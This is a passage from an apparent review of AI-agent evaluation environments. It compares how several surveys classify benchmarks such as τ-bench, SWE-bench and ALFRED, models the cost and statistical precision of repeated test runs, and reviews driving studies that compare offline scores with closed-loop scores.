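All five surveys classify environments by domain, but they draw the boundaries differently. Yehudai and colleagues include GAIA, AgentBench, OSWorld and AppWorld among generalist benchmarks, while Li and colleagues put those four into four different domains (deep research, cross-domain, graphical interfaces and tools). One survey lists SWE-bench under code, and another lists it under "optimization, systems and operations". A label such as "tool use" helps readers browse, but it gives little information about how an environment works, and two catalogues may apply it to different sets of environments.

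Determinism gets the least attention relative to its importance. It decides how many times a tester has to repeat a run, but none of the surveys records it for each environment. The surveys also barely distinguish static from dynamic environments, although Sager and colleagues return to the distinction when they discuss the gap between research and real use. They find that researchers commonly assume that nothing changes between an agent's actions, so that one screenshot after each action is enough, whereas on a real computer an email can arrive at any moment.

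### How the environments were chosen

The results of a classification depend on which papers the survey includes. Luo and colleagues describe their selection in the most detail. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work from 2013 to 2025 that mentioned reinforcement learning in its title or abstract. Papers from 2013 to 2016 also needed at least 80 citations, those from 2017 to 2020 needed 50, those from 2021 to 2023 needed 30, and those from 2024 or 2025 needed 8.

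Software then looked for papers that introduce or evaluate an environment. It dropped papers whose titles had words such as "algorithm", "theorem" or "survey", unless there was also a strong sign of an environment. It kept those whose titles had words such as "benchmark" or "simulator", or names ending in "-gym" or "-bench". If the title was unclear, it searched the abstract for phrases about introducing or releasing a benchmark. A second search, aimed at language models, used lower citation thresholds and automatically kept papers whose titles matched a list of well-known names such as WebArena and SWE-bench.

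This produced 2,183 papers. People labelled a core of just over 200 by hand, working double-blind, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the other 1,983. Luo and colleagues then inspected a 5% sample, which would be about 100 papers, and removed entries that they couldn't classify clearly. They chose the model partly because it scored 85% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But a model can do well on exam questions and still misjudge whether an abstract describes a partially observable environment. Comparing the model's labels with the human labels on the same 200 papers would have been a better check.

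The method works well for tracing what researchers have paid attention to over time. Outside work with language models, for instance, the share of games fell from 12.6% in 2015–2019 to 3.0% from 2020 on, robotics fell from 30.4% to 15.9%, and optimisation problems such as routing and logistics rose to 48.6%. The method is less suited to finding environments to reuse, because a sound but little-known benchmark won't pass the citation threshold. Lacoste and colleagues complained that many benchmarks stay unknown because they are hard to set up.

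Sager and colleagues relied more on human judgement. They began with keyword searches and their own knowledge, then followed each paper's references and the later papers that cited it until they found nothing else relevant. Two researchers selected papers independently and settled their differences by discussion. About a third of the works they cite are preprints.

### What the coded tables contain

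Li and colleagues list 178 environments, one per row. Each row gives the environment's domain, size, form of observations, observability, number of agents, and type of action, and whether it is offline or online.

| Domain | Environments | Fully observable | Multi-agent | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interfaces (web, desktop, mobile) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Deep research | 24 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
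| Embodied | 18 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Games | 33 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Tools | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist and cross-domain | 43 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| **All** | **178** | **26** | **19** | **21** |

Only 19 environments have more than one agent, and 14 of those are games. The other five are the driving simulator MetaDrive, the robot-arm environment RoboFactory, the embodied environment Nexus, τ²-Bench, and ESG in the specialist group. All 46 environments for graphical interfaces and deep research are partially observable and have a single agent. The list therefore has no test in which two agents edit the same document or compete for the same item in a web shop.

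Crossing observability with the number of agents leaves one cell almost empty:

| | One agent | Several agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observable | 135 | 17 | 152 |
| Fully observable | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| All | 159 | 19 | 178 |

The two fully observable multi-agent environments are Nexus and a game called HLA. It would be easy to conclude that the two attributes don't go together, but the totals don't support that. If observability and number of agents were unrelated, the expected number in that cell would be

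$$\frac{26 \times 19}{178} \approx 2.8$$

so two is about what chance would produce. The cell is nearly empty because each of its values is rare. Nor is there anything difficult about the combination. Go, chess and shogi all belong there, and Luo and colleagues have them in a single row of their multi-agent table.

That table also shows how much a count depends on which environments are selected. Luo and colleagues list 37 rows of representative multi-agent environments and 35 of single-agent ones, which suggests that the two kinds are about equally common. Li and colleagues concentrate on language-model agents and leave out older multi-agent environments such as the card game Hanabi and the StarCraft challenges. Only two names from the 37 multi-agent rows, TextArena and τ-bench, appear in Li and colleagues' coded tables. The shortage of multi-agent environments that Li and colleagues point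 to is therefore a shortage in work on language models. Researchers who want such an environment may be able to adapt an older one instead of building a new one.

Some of Luo and colleagues' multi-agent rows wouldn't fill the gap, though, because they describe several models sharing one job. MetaGPT is a team of language models acting as product manager, engineer and tester, and Mobile-Agent-v2 divides phone operation between a navigator and an interactor. This division makes the system under test multi-agent, but not necessarily the environment.

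Many of the 26 fully observable environments are little more than written questions. In KOR-Bench, the prompt contains all the rules and the whole problem. In MBPP, a model writes a short function from a description. The agent can see everything in such tests because there is nothing to explore. Comparing average scores on these 26 environments with those on the other 152 would partly compare written questions with tasks that take many steps, so any difference couldn't be attributed to observability.

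The four coded attributes do little to separate the environments, which is a bigger problem for choosing one to reuse. Observability, number of agents and offline or online have two values each, and actions have three (discrete, continuous or mixed), which gives 24 possible combinations. Eleven are empty, and 88 of the 178 environments are partially observable, single-agent, discrete and online. Those 88 include both WebShop, a simulated shop that a tester can reset, and WebVoyager, which sends agents to live websites that their owners may redesign at any time. A column for determinism would have helped to separate the two, and one for who controls the environment would have done so more reliably.

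### Doubtful and disputed codes

A few of the codes look wrong, and others depend on a choice that the survey doesn't spell out.

Li and colleagues probably misclassify ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks such as heating a potato and putting it on a table. They code it as offline because, on their account, testers compare an agent's predicted actions with recorded human-annotated ones. ALFRED includes a large set of expert demonstrations, but they are for training agents. In its main test, the agent acts in a simulated house, and its score depends on where the objects end up and in what condition. By the survey's own definition, that is online. Li and colleagues also describe ALFRED's tasks elsewhere as long, with irreversible changes of state, which is hard to reconcile with a test that only matches actions one at a time. The likely cause of the error is that many benchmarks contain both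 recordings and a running environment, but the survey's table allows only one entry for each benchmark.

Of the three examples of open-loop environments, the tables label HuggingGPT and TaskLAMA as online and TaskBench as offline. The online label is easier to defend for HuggingGPT than for TaskLAMA, because HuggingGPT seems to actually carry out its finished plan. Li and colleagues say that it takes in no feedback "during execution". The tables have no column for loop type, so readers can't tell an online test with feedback from one without.

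A loop-type column would be hard to fill in Li and colleagues' table because the same benchmark can be run with an open or a closed loop, as SWE-bench has been. According to Zhu and colleagues, the original version put the relevant code into the prompt and had the model write a patch directly, which is an open loop. The best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the reported problems. Later groups closed the loop by giving their agents a terminal in which to search and edit files, though the tasks and the unit tests that score them could stay the same. The table has one row for SWE-bench, so a single value for loop type would be wrong for one of the two set-ups.

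Li and colleagues classify τ-bench as single-agent and τ²-Bench as multi-agent, apparently because they count a simulated user as an agent only if it can use tools. They also classify UserBench, where an agent has to draw out what a simulated user wants, as single-agent, which fits this rule. But one label for all of τ²-Bench is too coarse. The tables list 165 tasks for τ-bench and 279 for τ²-Bench. If τ²-Bench kept all the earlier airline and retail tasks, customers have tools in only 114 of its 279 tasks.

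Luo and colleagues classify τ-bench as multi-agent, but their entry seems to merge two versions of the benchmark. It cites the 2024 paper, yet labels the benchmark "Airline/Telecom" in one table and "Dual-Control" in another. The telecom domain and dual control were only introduced in 2025, with τ²-Bench. Under the rule about tools, the multi-agent label would be correct for τ²-Bench but not for the original τ-bench. Recording version numbers in the catalogue would avoid this problem.

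Mind2Web, which uses saved pages from real websites, has classifications that seem to conflict. Li and colleagues classify it as offline. Zhu and colleagues place it among the "fully dynamic and real-world benchmarks" and rank WebArena, whose websites do respond to the agent, one step lower as only semi-real. Both classifications are defensible, because Li and colleagues consider whether anything happens when the agent clicks, while Zhu and colleagues rank how closely the pages resemble the real web. But a reader who took "dynamic" to mean that the pages respond to the agent would choose the wrong benchmark.

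Surveys also disagree about what counts as an environment. Zhu and colleagues mention BigCodeBench among early coding tests that they say don't involve a code environment, but Li and colleagues classify it as an online, fully observable environment. Li and colleagues label all 20 of their code benchmarks online, including MBPP, presumably because a computer runs the resulting program. Yet they label V-GameGym offline, even though the model in it writes a game that then runs in a sandbox. They also classify Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 exam questions, as online and partially observable, which makes little sense unless the agent may search the web for the answers.

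Finally, some rows cover whole collections. OpenAI Gym, for example, is a library that includes Frozen Lake and a pole-balancing task. Li and colleagues code the library as partially observable, but Luo and colleagues give its classic control tasks as examples of full observability, since the agent receives exact readings of the physical system. Both could be right about some part of the library, so a tester needs the value for the particular task.

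### Whether two coders would agree

The surveys don't show whether independent coders would usually classify an environment the same way. Li and colleagues give definitions and tables but no coding procedure or agreement rate. Luo and colleagues used double-blind labelling for their core papers, so they could have calculated agreement, but they report no figure. Sager and colleagues say they reached consensus, which can improve the final list while hiding how often they disagreed at first.

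Environments that appear in more than one survey offer a rough substitute. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ that two coders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Luo and colleagues give the observability of 12 environments that also appear in Li and colleagues' tables, including WebArena, OSWorld, Habitat and TextArena. The two surveys agree on 11 and differ on OpenAI Gym, so observed agreement ($p_o$) is 92%. But Li and colleagues code all 12 as partially observable, so the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) is also 92% and kappa is exactly 0. Somebody who wrote "partial" in every row would have agreed with Luo and colleagues just as often. The sample contains too few fully observable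 environments to test whether the coders can recognise one, so this result doesn't show that they were careless.

Sixteen environments appear in both sets of tables. The surveys agree on the number of agents for 15 of them and differ on τ-bench, which gives a kappa of about 0.64. That is respectable, but it depends on the two environments that Luo and colleagues count as multi-agent, τ-bench and TextArena. If the surveys had also disagreed about TextArena, kappa would have been 0.

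A proper study would cover perhaps a hundred environments, including many with the rare values, and have two people classify each one from its software rather than from the paper's abstract. Given the disputes above, it should probably also use a separate row for each version and each way of running the test, and have a written rule for how to classify simulated users.

### Cost and quality

Counts like these show which combinations researchers have tried. None of the 46 interface and research environments is multi-agent, which is useful to know when deciding what to build next, even if the survey missed a few multi-agent ones. The counts don't measure the price or quality of the environments.

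Size is the only column in Li and colleagues' tables that might seem to bear on cost, but its units vary. It ranges from 20 for PaperBench to 931,900 for SmartPlay, which can hardly be counts of the same thing. Even where the unit is clearly a task, readers can't tell from the number how many steps a task takes, what the model calls cost, whether each attempt needs a virtual machine, or how many repeats a stable average requires. Benchmarks often omit this information. Yehudai and colleagues list cost-efficiency, safety and robustness among the main gaps in agent evaluation.

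These taxonomies also leave out quality. τ-bench gets the same classification whether or not its answer key is correct, even though the cleaned version of its airline tasks dropped 24 of the original 50. Li and colleagues discuss how to check environments for correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and conclude that only correctness has well-established methods. But they don't rate the 178 environments on any of the four. To decide whether an old result is still meaningful, a tester would also need facts about the evaluation as a whole, such as how much effort went into prompting the agent, who or what did the scoring, and whether having seen the tasks in training would help a model.

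## What theory predicts about the cost of combining attributes

None of these surveys records what an environment costs to use, but some arithmetic shows where each attribute should enter the bill. The following model and the worked examples built on it are the author's own calculation:

$$C = C_{\text{build}} + (N \times k \times L \times c) + C_{\text{validate}} + C_{\text{port}}$$

The term in brackets is the cost of running one agent, which is the product of the number of tasks ($N$), the runs per task ($k$), the number of line-ups of other agents ($L$) and the price of one episode ($c$). A tester who reuses an environment pays this term again for every new agent, but pays the other three terms only once if the environment stays the same and works properly. Because the four factors multiply, two attributes that raise different factors add more to the cost together than the sum of what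 each would add alone.

On the airline tasks, $N$ is 50, and $L$ is 1 if a single model plays every customer. Claude Opus 4.1 cost \$180.49 on the 2025 leaderboard, so $c$ is about \$3.61, assuming one attempt at each task. Eight attempts at each would have cost about \$1,444.

| Attribute | Where it enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | $c$ | The agent calls its model at every step and rereads the history |
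| Offline test | lower $c$, different building cost | No environment has to run, but somebody has to record the trajectories |
| Partial observability | $c$ and building | The agent spends steps looking things up, and designers have to make the missing facts findable |
| Nondeterminism | $k$ and validation | Scores vary between runs, and the verifier has to accept every correct outcome |
| Several agents | $L$, $c$ and often $k$ | Partners differ, and each one needs model calls |
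| Multimodal observations | $c$ and porting | Images can use more tokens than text, and a new harness has to deliver them |

Closed loops and partial observability make each other more expensive, because the agent has to look up what it can't see and then reread the results at later steps. Suppose each step adds $d$ tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) to the history. An agent that takes $T$ steps and rereads the whole history at each one reads $dT(T+1)/2$ tokens in total. At the airline test's limit of 30 actions, that is $465d$, compared with $30d$ if it read everything once. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which narrows the gap, but extra look-ups still raise the price of an episode by more than their share of the steps.

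### How many runs a score needs

Nondeterminism raises the cost through $k$, and the $k$ needed depends on how precise the score has to be. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the error in a mean score from two sources of random variation.

The first source of variance is random variation between runs. Suppose an agent solves task $i$ with probability $\rho_i$. A single run scores 0 or 1, with variance $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$, and the average of $k$ independent runs has variance $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)/k$. Averaging over $N$ tasks divides the variance by $N$ again, so this source contributes $V_w/(Nk)$, where the within-task variance $V_w$ is the mean of $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$ over the tasks.

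The other is luck in the choice of tasks. If the $N$ tasks are a random sample of those that the designers might have written, another sample could have been easier or harder. The between-task variance $V_b$ measures how much $\rho_i$ differs from task to task, and it contributes $V_b/N$. The two contributions add, so the standard error of the mean score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_b}{N} + \frac{V_w}{Nk}}$$

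Many comparisons concern a fixed set of tasks, for example which of two agents does better on these 50 airline tasks. Anyone who repeats the comparison will use the same 50, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and only the second term counts:

$$SE_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{Nk}}$$

More runs can reduce this error as far as the budget allows, but the error in a claim about customer service in general also includes $V_b/N$, which repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce.

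Take $N = 100$ and $V_w = 0.09$, the value that results if the agent's chance of success on every task is either 10% or 90%. When a tester compares two such agents on the same fixed tasks, the variances of their scores add:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.09}{100\,k}} \approx \frac{0.042}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Reducing this error to 1.5 percentage points takes 8 runs per task, or 1,600 episodes for the two agents. Even then, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only if the agents' scores differ by at least about 3 points. Halving the error again would take 6,400 episodes. The assumed $V_w$ is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements on two sets of research questions that imply values between roughly 0.03 and 0.11.

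Randomness in the environment affects $V_w$ only through each task's success probability $\rho$, because a score of 0 or 1 has variance $\rho(1-\rho)$ whatever the source of the randomness. A random customer therefore increases the variance only by moving $\rho$ closer to one half. If the agent would fail a task with every possible customer, random customers make no difference. $V_w$ can't exceed 0.25, and at that value the comparison takes 23 runs per task. A deterministic environment may also need repeated runs, since the agent's language model usually samples its output. $V_w$ would be 0 only if the agent and environment were both deterministic, and then 200 episodes would be enough for the comparison.

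Freezing the randomness to avoid these runs can move the uncertainty elsewhere. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model answering true/false questions, with its chances of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero makes it always give its likelier answer, which removes $V_w$ but triples $V_b$ from 1/12 to 1/4. Fixing the random seed for the airline's customers can have a similar effect. Reruns vary less, but the score is no better a guide to how the agent would do with customers who answered differently.

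### Two mistakes about repeated runs

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gets the effect of repeated runs backwards. Roitman gives the standard error for $N$ tasks and a success rate $p$ as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points for 500 tasks and $p = 0.4$. That is correct for one run of each task, if the tasks are a random sample. For stochastic environments, Roitman says to multiply by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of runs per task. Four runs would double the interval to ±8.6 points, so collecting more data would make the score less certain.

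The correct operation is a division, and it applies to only part of the variance. For one run of a randomly chosen task, $p(1-p) = V_b + V_w$. If $V_w$ is again 0.09, $V_b$ is 0.15, and Roitman's example gives these 95% intervals:

| Rule | 1 run per task | 4 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $\sqrt{k}$ | ±4.3 points | ±8.6 points |
| Divide the whole error by $\sqrt{k}$ | ±4.3 | ±2.1 |
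| Both terms, tasks as a random sample | ±4.3 | ±3.6 |
| Second term only, fixed tasks | ±2.6 | ±1.3 |

Dividing the whole error by $\sqrt{k}$ is also a mistake, because it treats 2,000 runs of 500 tasks as 2,000 different tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give this pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they use the correct one later in the same paper. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The pooled error was 2.5 points, far below the 7.3-point error for the wider population of tasks. It was somewhat too large for the fixed tasks, where the within-task error was only 2.0 points.

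Roitman also describes three to five runs per task as common practice for stochastic benchmarks. With that many runs, the error in the comparison of two agents on 100 tasks would be 1.9 to 2.4 points, which is low enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

A tester needs an estimate of the variance to plan the number of runs, and a few runs give only a rough one. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) uses eight runs as standard and calculates the standard deviation of their overall scores, an estimate that is uncertain by about 27%. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding in business software, calculates its interval from only five overall scores.

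*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) instead calculates the variance within each task and combines the results. This makes better use of the data, because 100 tasks provide 100 small samples of the agent's inconsistency. With only three runs per task, though, its 95% interval may not contain the true score 95% of the time. The method also assumes tasks are independent, so it will understate the error if a slow server spoils every task in one run, even though the overall scores will show the drop.

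### More tasks or more runs

For claims about tasks in general, adding tasks improves precision more than repeating the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a budget of 400 episodes when $V_b$ is about five times $V_w$. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. They recommend using every available task before adding runs.

This advice suits someone reusing an environment whose tasks already exist, but new tasks aren't free to the people who write and check them. If making a task costs $b$ and running it once costs $c$, the cheapest way to reach a given error is to use about

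$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{V_b} \times \frac{b}{c}}$$

runs per task. Suppose that $V_w = 0.09$, $V_b = 0.16$, a task costs \$200 to make and validate, and an episode costs \$2. Then $k^*$ is 7.5. If ten agents will use the tasks, each agent's share of the \$200 falls to \$20 and $k^*$ to about 2.4. The more often people expect to reuse an environment, the more sense it makes to build many tasks and run each a few times.

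Even many tasks in a single environment can give false confidence. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one, because questions on the same passage aren't independent. Agent tasks that share a database may have the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu also apply their formula to whole scenarios, each made up of a set of tools and a starting state. At that level, 100 tasks at one airline count as a sample of one company, even if the agent repeats them many times.

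### Line-ups of other agents

Suppose that four booking agents compete for the last seats on a flight. One is the agent being tested, and the tester has five partner models to fill the other three places. If the places are interchangeable and a model can fill more than one of them, the number of possible line-ups is

$$\binom{5+3-1}{3} = \binom{7}{3} = 35$$

Giving each place a different role raises the number to $5^3 = 125$, while forbidding repeats lowers it to 10.

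With 35 line-ups and 8 runs per task for each, comparing two agents on 100 tasks takes 56,000 episodes, against 1,600 for a single-agent comparison. Each episode also needs model calls for four agents rather than one. If all four cost about the same, the total bill is 140 times as large. The results also go out of date quickly, because adding a sixth partner model creates 21 new line-ups that every agent already tested has to play.

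Scoring each line-up separately and precisely takes this many episodes. A tester who only wants the average over partners can draw a line-up at random for each run. Differences between partners then become part of $V_w$, which can't exceed 0.25, so the comparison takes at most 23 runs per task, or 4,600 episodes. The same method works for an airline test with several customer models. However, a good average can hide a partner with whom the agent nearly always fails, and the average applies only to the chosen pool of partners.

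### How many environments cover the combinations

The number of combinations also multiplies. Loop type, observability, determinism and number of agents each have two values, which makes 16 combinations. The eight attributes of Li and colleagues make 256. Building an environment for each combination would multiply the building and validation costs, which are often the hardest to reduce.

Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that have many settings. A common solution is to choose a small number of test cases in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Testers call such a set a covering array. For four attributes, five environments are enough:

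| Loop | Observability | Transitions | Agents | Possible environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Full | Deterministic | One | a maze with a complete map, where the agent submits its whole route at once |
| Open | Partial | Nondeterministic | Several | a sealed-bid auction for airline seats, with ties broken by lot |
| Closed | Full | Nondeterministic | Several | backgammon |
| Closed | Partial | Deterministic | Several | Battleship |
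| Closed | Partial | Nondeterministic | One | the airline test, with the customer as part of the environment |

Any two of the first four columns contain all four possible pairs of values. For eight attributes, six environments are enough to cover every such pair. The first environment takes the simpler value of every attribute. Each attribute then takes its harder value in a different set of three of the other five environments. There are ten such sets, so the method works for up to ten attributes. Any two of these sets share at least one environment, where both attributes take their harder values. Each set also contains an environment that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed pairs. The first environment provides the pair of simpler values.

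Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three values. The five environments in the table cover 20 of the 32 possible triples for four attributes. One missing triple is full observability, deterministic transitions and several agents, which describes chess. Covering all 32 takes eight environments.

A covering array is useful for checking whether a harness can run many kinds of environment, where the main worry is that two features will clash, but it is a poor way to measure how an attribute affects scores. For example, backgammon and the airline test differ in observability and number of agents, but also in rules, length and subject matter, so a difference in score could come from any of these.

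Some of the 256 combinations are also impossible. Because an offline test only replays recordings, its loop type, determinism, number of agents and kind of simulator can't vary. The remaining three attributes (observability, type of action and form of observation) leave 8 offline combinations. Adding the 128 online ones gives 136 possible combinations.

The array of six would include some of the impossible combinations, such as an offline test with other agents that respond. One alternative uses eight environments: six online ones to cover the other seven attributes, and two offline tests with opposite values of the three attributes that can still vary offline.

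### The difficulty of finding the best policy

Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is to calculate the best policy from a complete description of an environment. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) settled the main cases with one agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) extended the analysis to agents that cooperate but have separate views of the environment. The following results are for a finite horizon, meaning a limited number of steps. The proofs for partial observability and for several agents also assume that there are fewer steps than states.

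| What the agent or agents observe | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full state, one agent | P-complete | Solvable in polynomial time, but probably hard to speed up with many parallel processors |
| Nothing, one agent | NP-complete | A proposed plan is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one |
| Part of the state, one agent | PSPACE-complete | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but probably not in polynomial time |
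| Separate parts of the state, two or more cooperating agents | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. Polynomial time means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The last result is the firmest, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, whereas the differences between P, NP and PSPACE remain conjectures. Determinism also matters. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that parallel computers can solve the fully observable case very quickly if transitions are deterministic.

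Feedback makes an agent's search larger. An open-loop agent, which observes nothing after the start, has $2^5 = 32$ possible plans if it chooses between two actions at each of five steps. If the agent instead receives one of two observations after each action, its policy must specify an action for each of the 31 observation histories it might face before acting, which gives $2^{31}$, or about 2 billion, possible policies. Two such agents have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies.

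The jump to NEXP depends on the agents having separate views, not just on the number of policies. A single agent can plan from its belief about the state and consider one branch of the future at a time. With separate views, neither agent knows what the other has observed, so each choice has to fit with everything the other might do after any history it might have seen.

Bernstein and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about tiling an enormous board. Each agent sees a different square and must choose a tile for it. The agents avoid a penalty only if their answers fit together for every pair of squares they might receive, so their policies must contain a valid tiling of the entire board. The problem remains NEXP-hard even if the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. But if the agents could share everything at every step without penalty, they could plan as one agent, and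 the problem would return to one of the easier classes.

These results describe how hard it is, in the worst case, to find the best policy, and don't affect what an episode costs to run. An agent that takes 30 steps makes about 30 model calls in an environment from any row of the table. The results matter when designers are building and validating an environment and want a reference solution. The airline test avoids most of the difficulty because its designers only have to specify the correct final database, and any successful episode shows that the task is possible.

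The difficulty returns when scores have no obvious maximum. Suppose two booking agents with separate customers earn points for the total value of the seats they sell. If they earn 60 points, the tester may want to know whether the best possible pair would have earned 65 or 200. In general, no efficient algorithm can determine this, so designers may have to use small cases, tasks built around a known solution, or the best score achieved so far.

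Even the P-complete case is little practical help with a realistic database, because the time needed grows with the number of states. If each of the airline's 2,000 reservations could only be active or cancelled, the database would already have $2^{2000}$ possible states.

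## Experiments that change one attribute and keep the task

We can calculate where an attribute adds to the cost of a test, but we need an experiment to measure how much it changes the scores. Ideally, the experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks and change only that attribute. Hardly any studies do this, because the scoring rule, the wording of the task or the agent's tools usually change too. The most thorough work is on self-driving cars. Road tests are dangerous and simulators are slow, so researchers have long wanted to know whether recordings could replace them.

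For self-driving cars, a test on recordings is usually called "open-loop", but most such tests are offline. The planner, the program that decides where the car goes, receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, which the tester compares with what a human driver did.

### Recorded driving against simulated driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models and scored each one offline and in closed loop. The offline score was the average squared error in the predicted steering angle. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips that the model completed in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town absent from its training data. The absolute correlation between the two scores was only 0.39. Two models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The model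 that crashed had made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which was obscured by averaging its errors.

Codevilla and colleagues then improved the offline test without closing the loop. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included side-facing cameras. Both changes add views that a car would have after drifting off course. (All these figures leave out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, which tends to lower a correlation.)

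In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that one kind of score could even rise as the other fell. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Offline | Closed loop, other cars replayed | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
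| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the offline score and the closed-loop score with reacting cars is about −0.77. PDM-Open had the best offline score but one of the worst closed-loop scores. It receives only its own recent motion and the centreline of its route, with no information about other cars.

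PDM-Hybrid is even stronger evidence against the offline score. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and lets a learned model adjust the rest. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives as well as it does with PDM-Closed. But the offline score covers eight seconds, and the learned adjustments double it from 42 to 84.

These columns differ in both the loop and the metric. The offline score measures distance from the human's path, while the closed-loop scores measure collisions, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effects of these two differences. It collects published results for systems tested both on NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. NAVSIM checks whether the planned path would hit anything, leave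 the road or make too little progress, so a planner can differ from the human and still score well.

Across the eight systems with both scores, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive had a rank correlation of 0.90 and put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. Plain distance from the human's path did far worse on a partly different set of seven systems. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the scores they print for the seven systems give about −0.14. The system with the smaller error drove better in 11 of 21 pairs, about what chance would give. It seems that much of the disagreement in the earlier studies came from the scoring rule, and that a better rule can recover much of the ranking from recordings alone.

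That conclusion depends on very few systems, which also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found a weaker relation. It asks vision-language models questions about driving scenes and then has the same models drive. The rank correlation between question-answering and driving performance was 0.66 for the most basic questions, 0.60 for questions that require combining parts of a scene, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

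Moving a scoring rule from recordings to a closed loop can also cause problems. Bench2Drive's comfort score uses thresholds that researchers fitted to expert human driving sampled ten times a second. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that earlier researchers hadn't asked whether the score still measures comfort in a closed loop.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose an agent on a good route has probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step. An offline test puts the agent back on the route after every mistake, so the agent makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps.

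In a closed loop, the next scene follows from the mistake. If the agent can never recover, its chance of still being on a good route after $T$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and the expected number of steps off the route is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 30$, the agent makes 0.6 mistakes on average in the offline test. In the closed loop, it spends an average of 7.7 steps off the route and has a 55% chance of finishing on the route.

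Most agents can recover from some mistakes. If an agent that has gone wrong gets back with probability $r$ at each step, the share of a long task that it spends off the route is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}$$

That is about 4% if $r$ is 0.5 but 29% if $r$ is 0.05. Both agents would score 98% offline, because an offline test measures $\varepsilon$ and never puts the agent where $r$ matters. Side-facing cameras improved Codevilla and colleagues' test because a model's error on views from off the route gives some information about $r$.

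The calculation also treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, which understates the error of agents trained on human recordings, because once they leave the route they face situations the humans never encountered. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on nuPlan, gives this as one reason why learned planners did well on recordings but struggled in the simulator.

Wang and colleagues describe how a slight tendency to drive too slowly could lead to larger problems over time. A planner that does this for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score on NAVSIM. On a longer route, the same planner could miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule, collect penalties for slowness and run out of time. They consider this mechanism plausible but haven't tested it.

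### Web and phone agents with more than one right route

Offline scores for web agents are often too low because the usual test accepts only the recorded action when several would work. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) asked 27 people to mark every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks, starting from suggestions by language models, and found an average of 2.95 per step. An agent that made no mistakes but chose at random among three valid actions at each step would match the recording about a third of the time, and its chance of matching every step of an eight-step task would be about 1 in 6,600.

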